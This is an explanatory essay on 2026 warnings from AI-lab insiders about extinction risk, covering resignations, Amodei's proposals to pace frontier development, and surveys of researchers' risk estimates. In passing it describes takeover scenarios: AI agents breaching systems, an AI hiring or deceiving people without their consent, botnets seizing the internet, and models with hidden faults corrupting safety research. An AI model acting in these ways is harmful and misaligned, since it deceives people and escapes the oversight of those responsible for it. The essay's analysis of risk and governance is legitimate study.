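| Speaker | What might happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Marks | Human extinction | No date | "Could" |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |

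Only Hubinger gave a number. He and Coxon could both be right even if people keep control of AI for the rest of the decade and AI kills nobody.

Some people outside the companies did not welcome this candour. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a chemical company's head of safety said that its next plant had a 10% chance of killing everyone, few people would praise his honesty and let the company carry on building. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times, "We need to stop AI now."

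The newspaper also reported the optimists' view that people, companies and governments usually fix dangerous problems as they appear, and that even a very strong AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world. Needing people would slow an attack down, which is a good reason to doubt that one could succeed overnight. But an AI with money and an internet connection could hire or deceive people, as human criminals already do, and so get their help without their informed consent.

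### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

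Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like Coxon's remark about the end of 2027, this can soon be checked. If nothing of the kind looks possible by September 2027, he will have overestimated the speed of progress.

His second reason also differs from his view in April 2025, when he thought the case for extinction risk still rested on theory. In 2026 he could cite a real incident, though it did little economic damage and hurt nobody.

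Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing progress doesn't mean halting training.

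He also explained that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show plenty of faults worth investigating, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

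This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but that is only one use of the time. The 2023 letter's signatories also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have worked on those without a better model to experiment on. Three years later Amodei asked for several of the same things.

Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

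Musk's version would fail to address much of what worries Amodei. A company can withhold a new model from the public and still use it to design the next one, so withholding it does not slow recursive self-improvement.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. The heads of three rival companies had publicly agreed with the idea, but its second and third steps depended on governments that had not agreed to it.

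Development also continued despite this agreement. In the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, according to Nolan.

### A six-week delay and a waiting period

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its models' weights better and improve alignment, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and planned to move more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

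Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days after a large improvement and let a regulator extend the wait. The delay is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before companies use it to help design the next one.

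How much this would slow progress depends on how often companies produce such models. If a company produces one every 180 days, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 194 days and reduce the number of generations per year by about 7%. A 75-day wait would stretch it to 255 days and reduce the number by almost 30%. Both percentages are probably too high, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. The 14-day wait would therefore be useful as a rehearsal but would hardly slow progress.

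The rest of the proposed law is much stricter than the light disclosure rules Amodei preferred in 2025. He now wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory outside testing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants authorities to be able to block training or release if a model's safeguards don't match its abilities.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own statement a few hours later. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits seem hard to enforce, because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, and a cap above human level would also require a way to measure intelligence beyond that level. A waiting period would require only start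 and end dates and an agreed list of models.

The sequel drew criticism from people who want more caution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed much of the policy. But he reported that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thought a careless company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the delayed training.

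Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei hadn't explained why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also asked Amodei to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. That would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only Amodei's other two reasons.

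### The reasoning they share

Coxon and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic should be in the race, but they and the others who spoke out reason similarly. They expect AI systems to speed up AI research, they don't think anyone knows how to align a system much more intelligent than people, and they think competition stops any single company from waiting until someone learns how.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that some AI systems improve parts of themselves, but he thinks none of them comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and newer programs rewrite some of their own code, but people designed the framework in each case. He compares starting such an acceleration to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists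 have made many of the components but nobody has got them to work together as a living cell. He also doubts that a system trained to optimise a given objective could invent something like calculus or general relativity, and he calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone.

Klainerman is right that a machine can improve its parts without setting off an explosion. But much of the employees' argument needs only a large acceleration, which could happen with people still involved. Suppose AI systems did 80% of the work on a new model ten times faster than people, and people did the other 20% at the usual speed. The whole job would take 28% of the original time. This is far short of a singularity, and the human share would keep the speed-up below a factor of five however fast the machines became. But a safety team that used to have a year between models would have a little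 over three months.

Good engineering may be enough for this kind of acceleration, without any new idea on the scale of calculus. Klainerman's objection is much stronger against the further claim that progress would keep accelerating until machines were far beyond human understanding. Coxon's fear of everyone dying by the end of the decade seems to depend on that claim, or something close to it.

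Safety researchers are probably the best sources on the second step, since they would know if a plan existed. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Pachocki and others hope that more capable models will help solve the problem by doing alignment research, though in the same blog post Pachocki called racing towards self-improvement risky and favoured binding rules. This hope is reasonable up to a point, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But a model with hidden faults might produce flawed safety research, and the people checking it would be relying on the kind of help they had reason to distrust.

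The lack of a plan doesn't show that disaster is likely. Engineers sometimes solve a problem piece by piece without a complete plan, and Hubinger, who says there is no plan, still seems to think that survival over the next decade is more likely than not.

### Leaving and staying

The third step, about competition, is also the main reason worried people give for staying. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei adds that a careful company can influence other companies. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Coxon called the decision to enter the race a "hubristic gamble".

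The gamble reduces the risk only if the benefit of a careful company competing outweighs the harm of making everyone hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and that raises both risks by a third, the overall risk returns to 20%. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Nobody can measure the two effects well enough to be sure, and a person whose career depends on the answer may be biased.

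A single employee faces a different choice, because they have little influence on the race whether they stay or go. A safety researcher may reasonably think their work is more useful inside a company that has the models. Coxon couldn't give that reason, because he worked on making models more capable. He said he first decided just to leave, and only then concluded that resigning publicly might be useful. He asked researchers who remained whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

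Earlier departures had other causes. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, left in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His complaint was about one company's priorities, and he soon joined Anthropic to continue the same research. He was working there when he signed the July 2026 letter.

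Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril. He meant several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and he also wrote about how hard it is to act on one's values. He wanted to spend time on poetry. His letter is much weaker evidence about extinction risk from AI than the posts by Coxon, who left Anthropic within a year of him.

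A researcher with Leike's objection can move to a company that spends more on safety. Moving again wouldn't resolve Coxon's objection, because he had already joined the company with the most cautious reputation and decided that the race itself was the problem. He said he was leaving the industry altogether. Christiano shares much of Coxon's assessment but has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, while saying that OpenAI is not on track.

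## What anonymous surveys of researchers find

Anonymous surveys can reach researchers who stay quiet in public, as well as those who sign letters or resign. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its latest results, about half of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. But roughly nine in ten of the researchers it invited did not reply, and surveys that asked different people different questions have produced quite different results.

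### Four rounds of questions

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on what they have published, regardless of their views on risk. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has drawn on six leading conferences and journals. For the December 2024 round, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

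The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio. Researchers answered it before GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face intrusion, so their answers can't show how they reacted to any of these. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

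Each respondent gets only a random selection of the questions. This keeps the questionnaire short and lets AI Impacts give two randomly chosen groups different wordings of a question. If large groups give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the cause, because the groups are otherwise alike.

The clearest example is the question of when machines will be able to do all human work, which AI Impacts asks in two ways. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

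| Round | Replies analysed | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### Every task and every occupation

The first wording is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it. The second wording is about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

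An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. The date for occupations therefore can't sensibly be later than the date for tasks, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group's two answers can't both be right.

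According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large and thinks the different definitions and wordings may contribute. The word "task" probably brings to mind something short and well defined, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a shop assistant, who makes many small judgements in a day. Respondents also answer questions about several particular jobs before the question about all jobs, which may remind them how hard the last few would be to automate.

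It is not obvious which wording is better, and averaging 2042 and 2098 doesn't settle the matter, because neither group gave the midpoint, 2070. People who want to argue that AGI is close quote 2042, but quoting 2098 to argue the opposite would be equally justified.

The trend is more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording hardly changed between rounds. Portfolio describes the wait for machines that can do every task as shrinking from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are time that passed between surveys, so the date researchers predicted moved 19 years earlier. Seventeen years of that shift came after the 2022 round, and ChatGPT appeared between that round and the next. The predicted date for every occupation moved almost thirty years later between 2016 and 2022, and has since moved 66 years earlier. Even so, the dates for tasks and occupations in a single round are 56 years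 apart, about three times the 19-year shift that made the news.

The 2042 in the table is the year in which the average of the researchers' forecasts reaches a 50% chance. It doesn't follow that half of all researchers expect such machines by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used for the 2023 answers. Each respondent gave either the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chance of success by three given dates. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve for 2023 also gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027, but few people quoted that figure.

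An older survey shows how much forecasts depend on the capability being forecast. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. More than a decade later, AI Impacts' respondents gave nearly the same date, but for machines that outperform everyone at everything.

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers how likely it was that an argument like I. J. Good's, that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion, was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 50% thought the argument unlikely to be right, 29% thought it likely, and the rest thought the chances were about even. Much of what laboratory employees warned of in 2026 depends on some version of this argument.

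On the same subject, respondents in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it could do every task better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds this absurd, because he thinks a machine with a completely different design that beats people at everything would be vastly better on the first day. "Better" doesn't strictly imply "vastly better", but he is probably right that many respondents had not thought through the definition, which is a reason to be careful with all their answers about it.

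### The extinction question

In 2016, respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of such machines, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts has since also asked directly how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

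In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The means are higher because a minority gave very high figures, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median. The question sets no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is inaccurate to report the answers as the chance that AI "wipes out humanity".

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% in a year is much less dramatic than it sounds, because people answer this kind of question in round numbers. If 20 of 100 researchers say 1%, 31 say 5%, 20 say 10% and 29 say 25%, the median is 5%. If two of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises from 11.0% to 11.1%.

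Something like this may well have happened. In 2024, AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all versions of the question, and 51% of the answers were 10% or higher. If about fifteen of the people who gave those higher answers had said 5% instead, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The mean of the direct question rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the answers vary so much that chance alone could easily have moved it by one point. The surveys therefore provide modest evidence that researchers became more worried, but no evidence that their worry doubled.

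The answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That overstates the disagreement a little, since three quarters of the answers were 1% or higher, and very few people would fly on an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing. But he is right that outsiders can't rely on 10% as the profession's view the way they can rely on a consensus in physics.

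Language models' answers vary less than researchers' do. Kauk put the same question to 241 models, and their median answer was also 10%, but the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of polls like this one, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

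Wording also affects these answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%. It asked others about that outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from any cause. Mentioning a particular cause presumably made the outcome easier to imagine. The later rise in the median, from 5% to 10%, is no bigger than the difference between these two wordings in 2023.

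The answer format can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that it had asked two groups for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The group that answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while the group that completed the phrase "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times lower. These people were not AI researchers, who use probabilities at work and would probably be more consistent. But AI Impacts also asks for percentages, and anyone facing a box marked with a percentage sign is more likely to type 1 or 5 than 0.001.

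In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines that can do every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A large part of the sample therefore fits both of the labels that news reports tend to give researchers, enthusiast and doomer.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

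Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* states the usual complaint about the 2023 round in its headline. One way this could happen is that researchers who worry a lot about AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about its future than those who find the subject silly.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom 1,489 answered a version of the extinction question in 2024. About 759 put the risk at 10% or more, and 730 put it lower. If everyone else invited would have answered less than 10%, only about 4% of all those invited would put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone else would have answered 10% or more, the share would be about 96%. The data alone can't rule out either figure.

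Neither extreme is at all plausible, so it helps to ask how lopsided the replies would have to be. Call a researcher worried if they would answer 10% or more:

| Assumption about who replies | Worried researchers among all those invited |
|---|---|
| Worried and unworried researchers are equally likely to reply | 51% |
| Worried researchers are twice as likely | 34% |
| Worried researchers are three times as likely | 26% |
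| Unworried researchers are twice as likely | 68% |

If only 10% of researchers were actually worried, they would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply as the others, with response rates of about 38% and 4%. A gap that large is conceivable for a survey advertised as being about extinction, but AI Impacts took care not to advertise its survey that way.

In the 2023 round, 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues argued that this rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people, and that they had limited the bias towards people interested in the subject. They gave few clues about the content before people agreed to take part, and they paid participants, which attracts some who have no interest in the subject. They also compared the groups they could identify and found that most had responded at similar rates.

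These precautions are sensible, but the last is weaker than it sounds, because you can look up the country or career stage of a researcher who didn't answer, but not their opinions. Even if two groups reply at the same rate, the more anxious members of each may be the ones who reply. Low response rates are normal, but they can still bias the results. The rate fell to about 10% in 2024.

Another complaint was about the number of people who had answered. In 2022, journalists often quoted the version of the question about losing control of AI, which only 162 of the 738 respondents had received. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that each respondent was asked about extinction-like outcomes in two ways, with four versions of the question overall. Almost everyone divided 100% among the five long-run effects, and respondents were then randomly assigned one of the direct questions. So the worry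 in the results doesn't depend on one small group or one wording. There is also little sign that people avoid the subject once they have started the survey, since 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents in 2024 (94%) answered the direct question.

Critics also doubt that the respondents are experts on AI risk. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 round, answers that AI Impacts set out to survey people who publish in machine learning and never claimed that these people had special knowledge of risk. The commenter points out that the preprint stresses how few of them had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. So the survey is good evidence of what the field believes, but much weaker evidence of whether AI will kill anyone.

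One likely bias works in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that frontier labs have published less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, and that AI Impacts thinks the labs' researchers are probably underrepresented. These researchers have access to unreleased models. If Samuel Marks is right about Anthropic, its most senior staff are the most concerned, though nobody knows whether the same is true at the other companies.

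So the share of published AI researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more may well be a third or a half, and is very unlikely to be as low as one in twenty-five. That is enough to reject the idea that only a handful of researchers take the danger seriously, but far from enough to show that most do.

### What researchers worry about first

University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns in an open-ended question, which did not suggest extinction or any other answer. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with another survey, in which half the respondents put that risk at 10% or more.

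A researcher may think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe at some unknown date and also be sure that deepfakes are doing damage now. If asked for her main concern, she will name only deepfakes. An open question of this kind records what people think of first, so it would miss a worry that everybody ranked second.

AI Impacts' own results fit this reading. In 2024 it asked researchers how much concern various possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. Among respondents, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly set goals. That last figure is much lower than the one for misinformation, but still high for a danger that hardly any of them would mention unprompted.

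Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts on which ideas from safety research they knew. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's argument about subgoals. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the safety ideas.

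This could mean that sceptics would worry more if they read more. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read about the subject, while people who find it unconvincing stop after the first article. To find out, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and compare the halves afterwards. The survey had only 111 respondents, too few to show much about the field as a whole, but it does suggest that many researchers who dismiss the case for extinction risk are rejecting a different argument from Hinton's.

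Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, 47% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted it to have more priority, compared with 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI Impacts' figure for 2024 was 72%. The 2021 paper described safety very broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. People can support that because they want fewer software faults, even if they aren't worried about extinction.

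### Whether scaling is enough

Surveyed researchers have been much more doubtful than several company heads, who expect present methods, with more computing power and data, to take them most of the way to AGI. A panel of researchers collected 475 responses to a questionnaire for a report on the future of AI research, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

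The language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed in 2022 were at least as sceptical. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, although they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

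LeCun can cite the AAAI result in support of his view, and it is decent evidence that he isn't an outlier. But the survey's phrase "current approaches" is vague. Companies were already training models to reason step by step and rewarding them for correct answers, which some respondents may have counted as scaling and others as a new method. The answers also predate eighteen months of further progress, and nobody has published a repeat of the survey.

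The AAAI result is also consistent with AI Impacts' date of 2042, because a researcher can expect machines to do everything by then and still think this will require a new invention.

### How fast they want to go

Not all researchers who see a serious risk from AI want to slow its development. In 2024, AI Impacts asked which speed of global AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the following five years. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster speed than at present, 34% chose a slower one, and 29% chose the current speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. About half of the same sample gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, so some of them must have chosen the current speed or a faster one.

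*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a poll, apparently the one Cybernews ran in October 2026, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But with 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points even if they were a random sample.

General optimism also varies a lot between surveys. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. A 2025 Pew Research Center report had found 56% among American experts and 17% among American adults. The drop may have little to do with events between the surveys, because Pew asked about the effect on the United States over the next twenty years and the two studies recruited different kinds of people. It is safer to quote the finding they share, that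 the public is far less optimistic than the professionals.

### Panels of chosen experts

AI Impacts surveys thousands of researchers once and never learns whether a particular person was right. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, asking questions whose answers it can later score. It also surveys superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events of all kinds.

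The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, the experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until some years later.

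The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition excludes plumbing, which AI Impacts includes, yet the panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042. The wording of AI Impacts' "every task" question may explain part of the difference, since its "every occupation" question gave a much later date than both of these.

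The panel also makes forecasts that people can check soon. One is about how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. They gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028 and the public by 2037. Over a few years, results like these should show which group to trust on similar questions, though a good record on software tasks is weak evidence of good judgement about extinction.

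Careful forecasters can also write confusing questions. For one question in 2025, panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute's summary presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But the two are different, because a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

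The panel has also estimated the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article republished by the Greek site Insider.gr, called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill us all. It concluded that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still disturbingly high. In the institute's earlier tournament, the median estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. AI Impacts' respondents give higher figures, partly because their question has no deadline and includes disempowerment.

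*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each item anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel, which wasn't asked about extinction, gave 18 of 24 types of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures, five types stayed above 10%, including one covering weapons and cyberattacks and another covering unemployment and inequality.

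The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the other surveys. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, and the botnet that Dario Amodei feared would meet the threshold even if nobody died.

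The 18 figures are also hard to combine. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but it would be only 10% if they were all names for the same event. The truth is somewhere in between, because a cyberattack could also be a case of dangerous capabilities and of concentrated power, which are separate items on the list. The panel is therefore more useful for ranking the risks than for judging the overall risk.

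Estimates of risk are higher when participants are chosen for their interest in the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community who attended a summit on existential security agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 25%, compared with 10% in AI Impacts' last round. They have thought about the question far longer than the average conference author, and most of them went into the field because they were already worried.

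Palisade Research, a nonprofit, used an even less random sample when it filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and says that the people who agreed tended to have something to say and that safety teams are overrepresented. Nobody has yet published an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at the frontier labs, which would most directly test what Coxon said about his colleagues.

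## Whether the warnings are sincere

Without an anonymous survey of staff at the frontier labs, outsiders can judge only indirectly whether people there believe their own warnings. Sceptics think the companies would issue the warnings whether or not they believed them, because fear is good for business. The companies' timing in 2026 made this suspicion understandable. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies published papers in June calling for a global slowdown, and that in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

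### How a warning could pay

Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned, argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made much the same case in October.

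Two days after the resignation, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that investors found the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". The reasoning is that a machine able to end civilisation must be very powerful, so it could presumably also do a lot of profitable work.

Warnings may also attract staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he said the labs find them tempting because they help to "recruit certain types of folks".

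Others suspect that the companies want regulation that only large firms can afford to obey. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline its competitors, and that LeCun has made a similar argument. A warning can also make a company seem honest. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies dating back to the 1940s that found people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to a sceptical audience.

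Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, thinks many of the people who warn about AI may be truly worried and still be showing off their technology without meaning to, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). The sceptics' best argument is that companies would issue these warnings whether or not they believed them, so we learn very little about their beliefs from the warnings.

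A company's public warning is only weak evidence that it believes in the danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company that believes in the danger has an 80% chance of warning the public, and a company that doesn't has a 60% chance, because warnings are good for business. After hearing a warning, someone who started out undecided should be only 57% sure that the company means it. An act that insincere people rarely perform is much better evidence. If a frightened employee were twenty times as likely as a calm one to give up valuable shares and denounce the company, someone who started out undecided should be 95% sure that an employee who did so was frightened.

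If the warnings were mainly marketing, they should have begun once the companies had something to sell, and people with nothing to sell should be calmer. Speakers should lose nothing by warning. They should sound less worried in private than in public, and anonymous estimates of the risk should be lower than signed ones. Each of these predictions can be checked, at least roughly.

### Warnings before products

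The fear of AI can't have started as advertising for chatbots. Turing and Good worried about machines taking control decades before anyone could sell such a machine. Legg discussed extinction in 2011, and Altman called superhuman machines a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI first sold access to a language model in 2020.

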